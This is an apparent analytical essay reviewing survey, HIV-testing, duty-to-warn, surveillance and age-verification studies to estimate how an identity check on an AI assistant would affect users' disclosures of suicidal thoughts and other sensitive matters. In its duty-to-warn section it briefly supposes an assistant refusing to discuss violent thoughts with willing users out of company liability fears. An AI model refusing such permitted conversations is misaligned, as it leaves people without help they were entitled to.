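*The Impact of Varying Levels of Confidentiality on Disclosure of Suicidal Thoughts* (2015) came closer to varying only the consequences of answering. In the study, 789 members of the US National Guard completed two measures of current suicidal thoughts. They knew that their answers to one could lead to a referral to on-site military mental health staff, and that the researchers would not report their answers to the other. On the private measure, 9.4 per cent said they were having such thoughts, compared with 6.0 per cent on the measure that could lead to a referral.

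Of those who said yes on the private measure, 61.5 per cent said no on the one that could lead to a referral, but 39.0 per cent of those who said yes on the referral measure said no in private. About 28 people said yes both times, 46 only in private and 18 only where staff might hear of it. Those 18 may have wanted the referral, or the two measures may have picked up different things. Some of the 46 were presumably inconsistent rather than afraid, so the net drop of about 27 people saying yes is a better estimate of the effect than the 61.5 per cent. The researchers did not vary the order of the two measures.

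Other Army records show that an official question about suicide may identify few of the soldiers who later attempt it. *Predicting suicide attempts among US Army soldiers* (2025) covers more than a million periodic health assessments between 2014 and 2019. Soldiers who had denied being suicidal accounted for 95 per cent of the suicide attempts in the following six months. Many of them may have answered truthfully and become suicidal later, so the figure doesn't measure how many lied.

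The same work also illustrates how names can help identify people at risk. Using administrative records, the researchers picked out the quarter of soldiers at highest risk, who accounted for 69.5 per cent of the attempts. The Army could do this only because it knew who the soldiers were. An AI company has no such records on its users, only their conversations.

Some people conceal things that are already on file. Nevin (2009), in *Low validity of self-report in identifying recent mental health diagnosis*, studied 15,195 US service members sent to Afghanistan and concluded that the official form they completed before deployment was poor at identifying those with a recent mental health diagnosis. Concealing a diagnosis that a military doctor has already recorded makes little sense if the fear is that the organisation will find out. Perhaps the service members were thinking of the person who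 would read the form, or did not think an old problem counted.

### Honesty or selection

Anonymous forms could bring in more admissions without making anybody more honest. Murdoch, Simon and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate*, describe three possible mechanisms:

1. The same people answer in either case, and those with something to hide are more honest when they are anonymous.
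2. People with something to hide tend to avoid surveys, and anonymity persuades some of them to take part.
3. Anonymity attracts affected people so strongly that they become over-represented.

Greater honesty and better participation by reluctant people both make a survey more accurate, while over-representation makes it less accurate. Only one person refused the British survey in Iraq, and the National Guard comparison surveyed the same people twice, so selection is a poor explanation for either result.

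Over-representation of suicidal people is a problem for a survey researcher but not for a company running an AI assistant. The company does lose disclosures if an identity check drives these people away, so the relevant figure is the number of disclosures per person asked to verify their identity, including those who leave.

Murdoch and colleagues tested the effect of privacy on 324 men who had served in the US forces around the time of the 1990–91 Gulf War and had applied to the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) for PTSD disability benefits. They randomly assigned each man one of three versions of a postal survey. The least private version had a visible code on the questionnaire. In the intermediate version, the code was on the return envelope, which staff separated from the questionnaire on arrival. In the most private version, men returned an unmarked questionnaire and posted a coded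 card separately. The researchers also randomly offered the men either $10 or $20.

More privacy did not reliably bring more replies or more disclosure. The response rates were 56.0 per cent with the code on the questionnaire, 63.3 per cent with the code on the envelope, and 62.3 per cent with full anonymity, and the differences could easily be due to chance. Among the men who replied, reports of sexual abuse were unexpectedly highest with the code on the envelope, at 33.3 per cent, compared with 14.8 per cent with the code on the questionnaire and 13.6 per cent with full anonymity.

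Differences in who replied may explain part of this. In the envelope group, 65.2 per cent of the men who replied had made a mental health visit to the VA in the past year, compared with 35.0 per cent of those who did not. In the fully anonymous group, the men who replied were, if anything, less likely to have made such a visit than those who did not. No one knows why the envelope appealed so much to men in treatment.

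Because the researchers assigned the men to groups randomly, dividing by everyone who received the survey avoids the problem of who replied. By that measure, about 8 per cent of the men reported sexual abuse in both the least and the most private groups, and 21 per cent did so in the middle group. The middle group's rate is still higher, so differences in who replied could explain it only if more abused men replied in that group, not merely if fewer other men did. The difference could also be due to chance. The researchers compared 11 sensitive answers, and the probability of a difference this large arising by chance was 0.007 for abuse alone. Multiplying by 11 to account for all the comparisons gives 0.077, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

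Men whose questionnaires carried a code, though, were more likely than those with full anonymity to report combat (90.2 against 74.5 per cent) and to screen positive for PTSD (85.2 against 75.8 per cent). Neither difference was statistically significant. The letter came on VA notepaper and told the men that the researchers had chosen them because they had filed a disability claim. A man whose income depended on having PTSD might well want his name next to his symptoms. If so, attaching a name can encourage disclosure when people expect the organisation to do something for them.

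Kessler and colleagues let soldiers decide whether to be identified. In three large surveys, they asked soldiers to take part and then asked separately for the details that would link their answers to Army records. The civilian academics running the surveys promised never to share these details with the Army. Between 21 and 31 per cent of the soldiers took part but withheld their identity.

Soldiers who withheld their identity reported slightly fewer problems than those who gave it. In the first batches of data, 15.5, 13.1 and 13.1 per cent of those who withheld it had any of five recent mental disorders, compared with 17.6, 13.2 and 14.3 per cent of those who gave it. Either dislike of giving a name has little to do with having a secret, or the most guarded soldiers didn't trust the anonymous option and hid their symptoms there too. Kessler and colleagues presume that, without the anonymous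 option, the soldiers who chose it would have refused to take part or under-reported their problems.

### Where a name made little difference

In a study of schoolchildren, asking for names had almost no effect on depression scores. Merino-Soto, Copez-Lonzoy and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Anonymity versus Examinee Name on a Measure of Depressive Symptoms*, randomly assigned classrooms at a school in Lima to complete a ten-question depression scale with or without names. The 189 pupils were 13 years old on average. The mean score was 2.90 with names and 2.98 without.

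This rules out a large effect on the average pupil. But with groups of this size, a difference of about 0.7 points in either direction, roughly a quarter of the mean score, is still plausible. The margin is probably wider because the researchers assigned whole classrooms. The average is also a poor measure of any effect on the few pupils who are seriously depressed. The British results differed mainly among people with the most symptoms, and such a difference would barely move the mean in a school where most pupils are well.

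Van De Looij-Jansen, Goldschmeding and De Wilde (2006) compared anonymous and confidential questionnaires among 704 Dutch adolescents, most of them 16 or 17. In *Comparison of Anonymous Versus Confidential Survey Procedures*, they report no significant difference on most health measures. The confidential group reported less alcohol use, and the boys in that group reported less aggressive behaviour, but both effects were small.

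The evidence on illegal drugs is limited. Horan, Westcott and colleagues, in *Drug usage*, randomly assigned 66 people to an anonymous questionnaire, an anonymous interview or an interview that began by verifying their name. Answers about illegal drugs differed between the groups, even though the researchers had promised confidentiality, while answers about legal drugs did not. None of these experiments comes closer to testing an identity check, but the sample was very small, and part of the difference may come from facing an interviewer rather than from giving a name.

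Kessler and colleagues describe the wider experimental literature as mixed. Some studies find that anonymity increases reports of embarrassing behaviour, and others find no effect, even for the same behaviour.

### Careless answers

All of this assumes that the extra admissions are true. In 2012, Yphtach Lelkes and colleagues challenged that assumption with three experiments on college students, published as *Complete Anonymity Compromises the Accuracy of Self-Reports*. Anonymity sometimes led the students to report more undesirable things about themselves, but it consistently made their answers less accurate. It also made them more likely to give whatever answer took the least effort. The researchers proposed that people who can't be held to their answers have less reason to think about them.

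Fear and colleagues thought it unlikely that their anonymous respondents had exaggerated, because nobody stood to gain from it. But careless answers could also have raised the figures. The PTSD checklist has 17 questions scored from 1 to 5, so someone who ticked boxes at random would score 51 on average, just above the cut-off of 50. They would also have about a 93 per cent chance of being counted as having a common mental disorder. If 5 per cent of the anonymous group had answered this way, its PTSD figure would have risen by about 3 percentage points and its figure for common mental disorders by nearly 4. The actual gaps between the anonymous and identifiable groups were 3.1 and 4.8 points.

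The data contain a hint of such behaviour. Sixteen people in the anonymous group did not state their sex, while everyone in the named group did. This may have been carelessness or equally caution, since only about a tenth of the sample were women and stating her sex could have made a woman easier to identify.

However, random ticking doesn't explain the answers about shame. For a statement that a third of people agree with, if 5 per cent of answers were random, the result would shift by less than 1 percentage point. The anonymous group was 12 points more likely to say they would be seen as weak and 9 points more likely to say seeking help would be embarrassing. Those differences look like candour, which makes it more plausible that candour also explains at least some of the PTSD difference.

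Other studies provide little evidence that anonymous respondents answer less carefully. In Lima, the anonymous pupils' answers to the ten questions were slightly more consistent with one another than the named pupils' answers (consistency coefficients of 0.74 and 0.63), although the difference was not statistically significant. Inattention should have made their answers less consistent. In Murdoch and colleagues' survey, the men were about equally likely to complete the sensitive questions at every level of privacy.

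Carelessness is probably also a smaller danger with AI assistants than with questionnaires. A student filling in a questionnaire for a researcher has little reason to be accurate, whereas someone who describes their symptoms to get advice will get worse advice if they are inaccurate. That incentive doesn't apply to jokes, fiction and attempts to provoke the assistant. A verified name might discourage some of these, so the provider would get fewer false warnings.

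Anonymous surveys can also undercount. Coffman, Coffman and Ericson, in *Size of LGBT Population and Magnitude of Anti-Gay Sentiment*, found that people substantially under-reported both their sexuality and their hostility to gay people even when they answered anonymously and in great privacy. The Army's anonymous percentages may therefore be too low, in which case the official form missed even more soldiers than the comparison suggests.

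### Promises of confidentiality

Companies that verify users promise to protect what they collect, as the British researchers did. Such promises seem to help somewhat. *Confidentiality assurances and response* (Singer, Von Thurn and Miller, 1995) pooled experiments that varied how strongly researchers assured people of confidentiality. Stronger assurances improved responses slightly when the questions were sensitive, but not in general.

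Timing may matter as well. In an earlier experiment, Singer found signs that asking people to sign a consent form before an interview made them more guarded, and that the data were better when they signed afterwards. The effects were neither large nor consistent. If they carry over to AI assistants, asking for a passport before the first message would inhibit users more than asking later. But a user who is asked for identification after describing a crime may feel trapped, which is unlikely with a survey consent form.

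People seem fairly willing to take part despite some risk of exposure. Kessler and colleagues cite experiments by Couper and colleagues in which that risk reduced participation only when exposure was virtually certain and the information could do damage. If the same holds for AI assistants, a vague worry about hackers should drive away few users, but a notice that the company passes certain conversations to the police could drive away many more of those with something to disclose.

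### Which subjects and which consequences

The results below are ordered roughly from the mildest consequences to the most serious. The "more private" answers were anonymous except in the National Guard, where soldiers knew only that nobody would report them. The ratio is the more private figure divided by the less private one.

| Who answered | What could follow from the less private answer | Subject | Less private | More private | Ratio |
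|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils in Lima | Nothing stated | Depression (mean score) | 2.90 | 2.98 | 1.0 |
| British personnel in Iraq | Nothing, by promise | Common mental disorders | 18.1% | 22.9% | 1.3 |
| British personnel in Iraq | Nothing, by promise | Probable PTSD | 1.7% | 4.8% | 2.8 |
| US soldiers, research form | A link to their health assessment | Suicidal thoughts | 3.0% | 5.1% | 1.7 |
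| US National Guard | Referral to military staff | Suicidal thoughts | 6.0% | 9.4% | 1.6 |
| US brigade, official form | Medical review and record | Conflict with family | 5.4% | 8.6% | 1.6 |
| US brigade, official form | Medical review and record | Losing control or hurting someone | 3.4% | 8.6% | 2.5 |
| US brigade, official form | Medical review and record | Suicidal thoughts | 1.2% | 4.7% | 3.9 |
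| US soldiers, official interview | Medical review and record | Suicidal thoughts | 0.9% | 5.1% | 5.7 |

The consequences people fear explain much of the variation. For suicidal thoughts, the ratio is below 2 when the answer goes to researchers or may lead to a referral, and between 4 and 6 when it becomes part of an official assessment. The subject also matters, as soldiers filling in the same official form were much more willing to mention family trouble than suicidal thoughts or the fear of hurting someone. The effects are large for admissions that suggest a person is dangerous, unfit for their work or weak, particularly when the reader has power over them. A name seems to make little difference to reports of ordinary low mood or to most of what healthy teenagers report about themselves.

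The veterans' survey is the main reason to doubt that this pattern is general. It is also the only one of these studies that asked about sexual abuse in detail. There is no comparable evidence for violence at home. For crime, the Dutch benefit claimants who hid their fraud from a computer fit the pattern, but that experiment had no anonymous group.

Nearly all the large ratios come from studies of soldiers. A soldier's employer also runs the medical service and decides when the soldier goes home, so one admission can affect the soldier's job, medical care and return home. An AI company doesn't have this power over most of its users. For users who believe the company's promises, an identity check is closer to the British named form or the linked research form, and a reasonable first guess is that it would prevent between a quarter and two-thirds of the relevant disclosures. Users who expect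 the company to alert the police, an employer or a family court are closer to the soldiers on the official form, who withheld between 60 and 80 per cent of admissions of suicidal thoughts or violent impulses.

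## What happened when real services began to record names or report users

The soldiers and pupils in those studies already had a form in front of them. Someone asked for a passport before typing anything can close the window, and no survey would count them. Researchers have also studied what people did after clinics, therapists and websites began recording their names or reporting them.

A person can respond to a service that asks for his name in three ways. He can stop using that kind of service altogether, move to a competitor that doesn't ask, or stay and say less. If a suicidal user stops using AI assistants, he gets no help from any of them. If he moves from Claude to another assistant, Anthropic gets no warning, but he may still get help. If he stays and says less, he might mention only that he is sleeping badly, and Anthropic would have his name without knowing that he is suicidal.

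### HIV tests under a name

In the 1990s, many public clinics in the US offered anonymous HIV tests, which identified each person by a code and never required a name. Other tests were confidential, which meant the clinic knew who the person was. A growing number of states then introduced name reporting, which gave the state health department the names of people who tested positive.

Opponents of name reporting expected it to deter people from HIV testing. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, cited a survey in which 72 per cent of people said they would take a test if the state used coded identifiers, and 61 per cent if it used names. In 1998, Allyn Nakashima and colleagues at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, published the change in the number of tests at publicly funded sites in six states after name reporting began.

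| State | All tests | Men who have sex with men | People who inject drugs | At-risk heterosexuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana | −10.5% | −4.3% | −15.0% | +10.5% |
| Michigan | −2.0% | +5.3% | −34.3% | +225.1% |
| Nebraska | +15.8% | +19.6% | +1.7% | +5.7% |
| Nevada | +48.4% | +12.5% | +18.9% | +303.3% |
| New Jersey | +21.3% | +22.4% | −0.6% | +462.9% |
| Tennessee | +62.8% | −4.1% | +16.6% | +603.8% |

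Total testing rose in four states and fell in the other two, where earlier trends had already pointed to a decline. The researchers concluded that name reporting did not appear to affect the use of testing. But testing fell among gay and bisexual men in two states and among people who inject drugs in three. These groups had the most to fear from a government list, since injecting drugs was a crime everywhere and some states still had laws against gay sex. Nakashima was careful about generalising, saying "I'd hate to speculate what would happen in every state," according to California Healthline's *HIV/AIDS*.

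The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison states. The start of name collection cannot explain the sevenfold rise in testing among heterosexuals in Tennessee, so something else was driving people to get tested. That may have masked a larger deterrent effect among gay and bisexual men, whose testing fell by 4 per cent, though the fall could also be noise.

Name reporting was also less intrusive than it sounds. Some states that introduced it kept anonymous testing, so people worried about being named could go to an anonymous site instead of forgoing the test. In a CDC study of why people put off testing, most respondents did not know their own state's reporting policy. They mostly delayed because they feared a positive result or thought they were unlikely to have been exposed, and fewer cited fear of having their name reported. A reporting policy can't deter people who don't know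 about it, whereas people asked for a passport know that their identity is being checked.

People who fear being named may also delay getting help rather than avoid it altogether. The ACLU cited a survey of AIDS patients in which those who tested positive in name-reporting states had an average CD4 count of 225, compared with 304 in other states. HIV destroys CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, so the lower count suggests that people in name-reporting states waited longer to get tested. But the states may have differed in other ways, such as access to doctors. The CDC also linked anonymous testing to entering medical care at an earlier stage of the disease, and noted that white and Asian or Pacific Islander gay and bisexual men chose it most often. Men who sought out an anonymous site may have been quicker to see a doctor anyway.

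The CDC supported anonymous testing because of both findings, even though it found no overall fall. The trade report *CDC recommends all states make anonymous HIV testing available* says the agency required states to offer anonymous testing as a condition of funding unless state law prohibited it.

Health departments wanted names partly so that they could help warn patients' sexual partners. UCSF (1999) described a study comparing people who had tested anonymously with people whose names had gone to the health department. In both groups, an average of four partners per person were notified. The named group's count included partners the department had contacted, so the department's help did not visibly increase the total. However, the anonymous group's figure was self-reported, and people may overstate how many partners they told.

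*Nondisclosure prosecutions and population health outcomes* covers a case where the feared consequence was prison. It examined HIV testing among gay and bisexual men in Ottawa between 2008 and 2011. During that time, the police publicised the prosecution of a local man for not telling partners that he had HIV. Testing did not change significantly after the publicity. Yet interviews with 27 local men revealed a belief that health departments openly shared patients' information with the police. Men who believed this could still have taken the test but told the nurse less about their partners, which a count of tests would not show.

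The closest example to a passport request comes from China, where some test sites ask for an identity card. *No Place Like Home?* asked 803 men who have sex with men to choose between hypothetical tests. On average, they valued not having to show the card about as much as getting a free test instead of paying $7.50. That is a modest amount, but the men varied a lot. Their average preference for not showing a card was 0.28 on the model's scale, with a standard deviation of 0.57. If preferences follow a bell curve, about three in ten men would rather show the card, and some of the others would pay far more than $7.50 to avoid it. These were questionnaire answers, though, so a man who said he would show his card might not do so at the clinic.

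### When a therapist has to warn someone

People can only take an HIV test or decline it, but in therapy they can attend and still leave things out. The therapist may have a legal duty to act on what they do say.

The duty comes from a killing in California. A patient at a University of California clinic told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and later did. *Tarasoff at Twenty-Five* reports that the clinicians tried to persuade him to stay in therapy, told the police and tried to have him committed, but did not warn her. In 1974 the state's highest court held that therapists must warn people whom their patients foreseeably endanger. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* explains that the court broadened this in 1976 to a duty of reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which could mean warning the victim, notifying the authorities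 or hospitalizing the patient.

Other states adopted versions of the rule at different times. Some require a warning, some only permit one, and some have no rule. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, used these differences to estimate the effect on homicide. With a fixed-effects model, he compared each state with itself before and after its law changed, using the other states to control for nationwide changes in the same year. He found that laws requiring a warning increased homicides by 5 per cent.

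Edwards's explanation is that the duty keeps dangerous people out of treatment that would have calmed them. Patients might avoid therapy because they know the therapist could report them. Therapists might also avoid the most dangerous patients because treating them brings a legal risk. Similarly, an AI company that fears liability could have its assistant refuse to discuss violent thoughts, even with users who are willing to talk about them.

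There is good reason to doubt the 5 per cent figure. For it to be right, about one in 21 homicides in a state with a mandatory law would have to be committed by someone whom therapy would have stopped, but who didn't get it because of the law. That seems high for a rule that many patients have probably never heard of.

States also didn't adopt these laws at random. A legislature might act after a notorious killing or while violence is rising, and homicide rates in the 1980s and 1990s rose and fell at different times in different states. A fixed-effects model accounts for permanent differences between states and shocks common to all of them, but not for a local crime wave that coincides with a new law. The estimate also shrank during the research. An early draft, which Behar (2010) reposted in *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment*, reported an effect nearly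 twice as large.

Edwards's dissertation, *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, includes estimates based on both national health statistics and police reports of killings by someone the victim knew. Separating out those killings makes sense because patients usually threaten people they know, so an effect found only in killings by strangers would be suspicious. But neither source records whether a killer had ever seen a therapist, or what he told one.

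The study is therefore weak evidence that a duty to warn causes deaths. It does show that a fair test of such a duty would have to count the patients who avoid treatment because of the law, as well as the people saved by warnings. Those patients are easier to overlook because nobody can identify them individually.

### Reading and searching after Snowden

In June 2013, newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), showing that the agency collected internet users' data on a huge scale. Websites worked as before and nobody asked users for their names, but people now thought it more likely that the government could see them. This makes the episode a test of the chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful speech or searches because they fear being watched or identified.

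Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted visits to 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". He took the subjects from a list of terrorism-related keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. The articles had more than 81 million views from January 2012 to August 2014. Average monthly views fell from 2,775,709 before the June 2013 revelations about NSA surveillance to 2,249,095 afterwards. Penney reports this as a fall of 19.5 per cent, but the correct figure from these averages is 19.0 per cent.

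A simple average would also fall if interest in terrorism had been declining all along. Penney therefore fitted the following model to the monthly totals:

views = β₀ + β₁ × month + β₂ × after + β₃ × months since June 2013 + error

Here β₁ is the trend before the revelations, β₂ is the sudden jump or drop when they appeared, and β₃ is the change in trend afterwards. The "after" variable is 0 before June 2013 and 1 from then on. He estimated β₂ at −995,085 views a month, about a third of the May 2013 total. The change in trend was significant only when he allowed for a surge of interest linked to a war. That result suggested a lasting effect.

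Penney acknowledges that he had no true control group, because the revelations affected everyone at once. He compared the 48 articles with other security-related articles and with Wikipedia's most popular ones. The Signpost's *Recent research* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, noted that counts combining phone and desktop visits go back only to 2015. If Penney's counts missed people reading on phones, some of the decline may reflect readers switching devices. But that switch would have been gradual, so it can't easily explain a drop of a third in one month.

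News events are a bigger problem. Bombs killed three people at the Boston Marathon in April 2013, and two men murdered a soldier on a London street in May. Both attacks probably led people to read articles about terrorism shortly before Snowden's revelations. Views in May were 7 per cent above the average for the whole earlier period, so they might have fallen in June anyway. The 19 per cent fall between the two averages is less sensitive to a single unusual month than the estimated drop of a third.

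Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, tracked Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries and had people rate how sensitive each term was. After the revelations about NSA surveillance, searches for terms that raters thought could get them into trouble with the US government fell by roughly 10 per cent. Tucker had seen reasons to expect no change. She wrote in a note, which Wittes (2014) published in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, that the revelations might not have interested most people.

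StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) described the change in Americans' searches as small but definite, and called two tweets that said Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration". The pattern across subjects is more useful here than the size of the change. According to Priceonomics, Americans did not cut back on personally sensitive searches, such as "gender reassignment", although people in other countries did. Americans who worried about the NSA had little reason to think that it cared about their sexuality. This fits the idea that people hide something from whoever they think might punish them for it. If so, news that an AI company reports threats to the police might stop people from disclosing violent thoughts but not eating disorders.

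Counts of visits and searches don't show which people kept using a service but changed their wording. A survey described in a reposted news article (Strategic Study India, 2016) gives some evidence of such changes. About 87 per cent of American adults had heard of the revelations, and about a third of those said they had changed how they used the internet or phone. Thirteen per cent said they avoided certain terms online, and 14 per cent said they had more conversations in person instead of by phone. These figures are self-reported, so some people may have intended to be more careful but not managed it.

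### Age checks on pornography sites

The best measurements of how people react to a request for a document come from pornography sites. Louisiana began requiring these sites to verify visitors' ages in January 2023. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) counts 25 states with such laws in force and reports that the Supreme Court upheld one of them 6–3 in June 2025.

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, studied Google searches before and after the laws. Pornhub, the largest site, obeyed the laws, while its main rival, XVideos, which is based in the Czech Republic, ignored them. To estimate what would have happened without a law, the researchers used a synthetic control. In its simplest form, this is a weighted average of states without a law, with the weights chosen to best match a state's searches before its law. The researchers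 had registered their hypotheses and main method in advance, so they could not choose the method that gave the most striking result.

Over the three months after a law took effect, searches for Pornhub fell by 51 per cent compared with the estimate. Searches for XVideos rose by 48.1 per cent, and searches for VPNs rose by 23.6 per cent. A VPN (virtual private network) makes a computer appear to be somewhere else, such as a state without the law. These percentages can't be added together to count people, because Google scales each search term separately. Google also locates people by their network address, so someone who appears to be in another state through a VPN isn't counted in their own state's figures.

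In most states, Pornhub blocked everybody instead of asking for documents. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025), the earlier version of the study, explains that Louisiana was the exception. Visitors there could prove their age through a state-linked system that told the site only that they were over 18. Searches for Pornhub in Louisiana still fell sharply, in much the same pattern as in the states where it blocked everyone. So a check that reveals no name may still drive away many visitors, though the data can't show whether they doubt that it protects their identity or just don't want to bother with it.

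### Where the visitors went

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) measured website visits directly in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*. Their data came from about 550,000 American internet users who had agreed to let software record their browsing. They compared states where Pornhub shut down with states where it hadn't yet or never did. The software was on users' own devices, so it also recorded visits made through a VPN.

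Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the top 25 adult sites, about 50 were on sites that never restricted access. Another 30 continued on restricted sites, which the researchers attribute mainly to VPNs. About 10 moved to unrestricted sites, and 10 disappeared. Of the time people had spent on restricted sites, about 59 per cent continued, and the rest split almost evenly between moving and leaving.

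Half of the time that users stopped spending on a restricted site went to its competitors, so a site that looked only at its own traffic would have overestimated how many people had given up pornography. An AI company would face the same problem if messages about suicide fell after it introduced an identity check. Some users might have moved to other services, and others might still use the assistant but no longer mention suicide.

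The panel's software did not record private browsing windows, which many people presumably use for pornography, and 87 per cent of the devices were desktop computers, although most people watch on their phones. The panel also included only adults. Young adults were less likely to stop than people aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs.

The UK has required age checks since July 2025, and most large sites introduced them instead of blocking the country. *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, tracked visits to 58 pornography sites. Visits fell sharply at the sites that introduced checks and were broadly stable overall at the 17 that never did, though 10 of those 17 gained visitors and one went from nearly 10,000 a day to around 25,000. The sites without checks are an imperfect comparison group because some of their visitors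 came from the sites with checks.

Pornhub said its UK visitors fell by 77 per cent, according to the BBC's *Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in*. The BBC could not verify this, but Google searches for the site had fallen by almost half. Some of the missing visitors were probably using VPNs. In a charity's survey reported in Newswav's *Nearly half of Britons watch porn on unregulated sites*, 47 per cent of respondents said they had watched less pornography since the age checks began. That is far more than the American browsing data would suggest, perhaps because people like to tell a charity that they are watching less.

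Most British users who proved their age did so without showing a document. Between July and November 2025, they used a face scan for 68 per cent of the completed checks on the pornography services that Ofcom analysed. Digital identity services accounted for only 2 per cent, and one company dropped them after a week because visitors gave up partway through. About eight in ten current and former users told Ofcom that they felt uncomfortable proving their age with a credit card, which is quick but directly linked to a name. This suggests that privacy mattered to them, though people may have chosen face scans as much for speed.

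Mehta, Jalilzade and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Regulation Increases Privacy Risk*, found that UK searches for VPNs rose by 89 per cent when the checks began. In the Reddit posts they examined, users mostly attributed their interest in VPNs to concerns about privacy and surveillance and to distrust of the companies that check ages. People posting in public would probably rather give these reasons than admit that they want to watch pornography. Even so, the distrust matters for assistants, since firms like Persona do similar work for AI companies.

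### Which case is closest to a chatbot

Of these cases, therapy under a duty to warn is the most similar to using an AI assistant. In both, a person seeks help through conversation and can keep talking while leaving out what frightens him. He also has to consider that the listener might report him, as some AI companies do with users they consider dangerous. HIV testing involves the same mix of shame and need, but the patient can't change the result by withholding information. South Korea's former real-name rule for websites is a more distant comparison because it applied to comments posted in public.

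Therapy also has the weakest data, and because a therapist already knows the patient's name, the duty to warn changed only what might happen after a disclosure. An identity check on an assistant makes it possible to identify more users, but may not change what the company does with what they tell it. The Army studies, which compared anonymous, linked and official forms, are a better guide to how much users would hold back after an identity check.

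The checks on pornography sites are a closer comparison for the moment when an assistant asks for identification. The visitor is alone at a screen, wants something he would be embarrassed to have linked to his name, and can find an alternative within seconds. Other assistants may not ask for identification, and some models can run on a person's own computer, where no company sees the conversation. This suggests that many users who refuse a check will switch to another assistant rather than give up on using one, although someone in a crisis may not be calm enough to look for an alternative.

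Although 59 per cent of restricted viewing continued, that figure would not apply to every kind of check. A VPN gets around a law that applies in one state, so it might help a New Yorker avoid an age check under the new law. It won't help someone whose Claude account Anthropic has flagged, because the request for identification applies to his account wherever he appears to be. He would have to show his passport, find another assistant or give up. A pornography viewer loses little by switching sites, but someone who has spent months telling one assistant about his marriage would have to start again. That gives him a reason to verify and stay, and then to be more careful about what he says.

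## What people tell chatbots, and what they say about identification

How much such a user could lose depends on what they tell the assistant now. People already confide a great deal in chatbots, often from accounts linked to an email address, phone number or payment card. Since those links haven't stopped them, anyone who expects a passport check to do so needs to explain why it would be different.

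### How often people disclose now

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users when the estimate came out in October 2025, so this is about 1.2 million people, the figure given in the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. About one message in 2,000 contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking.

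OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of what counts as a sign, had mental health experts review them, and used a system that flags matching conversations. Because such conversations are rare, even a low error rate can make many of the flags wrong. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 users write about suicidal plans, and that the system catches 80 of them but wrongly flags 70 of the other 99,900. It then flags 150 people, or 0.15 per cent of users, and nearly half of those flags are mistakes, even though it wrongly flags less than 0.1 per cent of the users who didn't write about such plans. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases, but it gives no error rates. It also warns that the estimates may change materially.

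The figure is far below the 5.1 per cent of US soldiers who reported suicidal thoughts anonymously. But it covers a single week, counts only signs of planning or intent, and misses people who have suicidal thoughts but write about something else, such as their sleep. It is still a useful baseline because OpenAI's age checks seem to have only just begun to reach adults at the time, so it mostly describes what people wrote before anyone asked them for an identity document.

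For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. Of these users, 237 also donated chat histories, and a language model sorted the messages by how much the user revealed. Of the conversations with high disclosure, 60.8 per cent involved emotional distress, 18.0 per cent suicidal thoughts and 17.5 per cent substance use.

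These are shares of the most revealing conversations, not of all conversations or all users, so the 18.0 per cent is not comparable with OpenAI's 0.15 per cent. Romantic or intimate role-play appeared in 68.0 per cent of the donated sessions, and risky or dark role-play in 30.7 per cent. The supplement to the journal version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, summarises a few sessions on each topic. In one that the software classed as emotional support, the user asks a wise being for the strength to carry on a legacy in an ongoing conflict, and seems to be playing a fantasy hero rather than describing real trouble. In another, classed as dark role-play, the user shares his methods for making methamphetamine, though it is unclear from the summary whether he had ever made any.

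Compared with the 894 participants who did not donate their chats, donors were more often single, had used the service for longer, reported lower well-being and were more comfortable disclosing things to chatbots. Each extra point on the disclosure scale was associated with about 46 per cent higher odds of donating. Donors also used chatbots less intensively, according to the supplement's regression table, but the supplement's text states the opposite.

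Donors could choose which conversations to share and delete passages beforehand. The sample therefore over-represents people who disclose readily, but it may include too few of their most embarrassing moments, and nobody can tell which bias is larger.

In the full survey, people with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were somewhat more willing to disclose things to chatbots. If an identity check deterred them, they would have fewer people to tell instead.

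*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) studied WildChat, a collection of a million conversations whose users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their data. Over 70 per cent of the sampled queries contained something that software recognised as personal information, even though WildChat's creators had already removed some personal details. Almost 15 per cent touched on a sensitive topic such as sexual preferences or drug use.

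The 70 per cent figure is less alarming than it sounds, because most of the detected items were names of people and organisations, and the people named in stories may be invented. Mireshghallah and colleagues also note that the free service may have encouraged sensitive or forbidden uses. Some people may have used it to write what they would not have written from their own accounts. If so, WildChat is better evidence of what people disclose when they feel unidentified than of what they will disclose to anyone.

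### What users say they will share

Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, in *Hoovered up as a data point*, asked 211 people in the UK who used chatbots at least monthly how willing they would be to share 12 kinds of information. Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, in *From Awareness to Practice*, asked 267 American users which kinds of information they were hesitant to share. They recruited the Americans, most of whom were under 35, through social media and acquaintances.

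| Information | UK users "not at all willing" to share it | US users hesitant to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank or credit card details | 93.4% | 94.8% |
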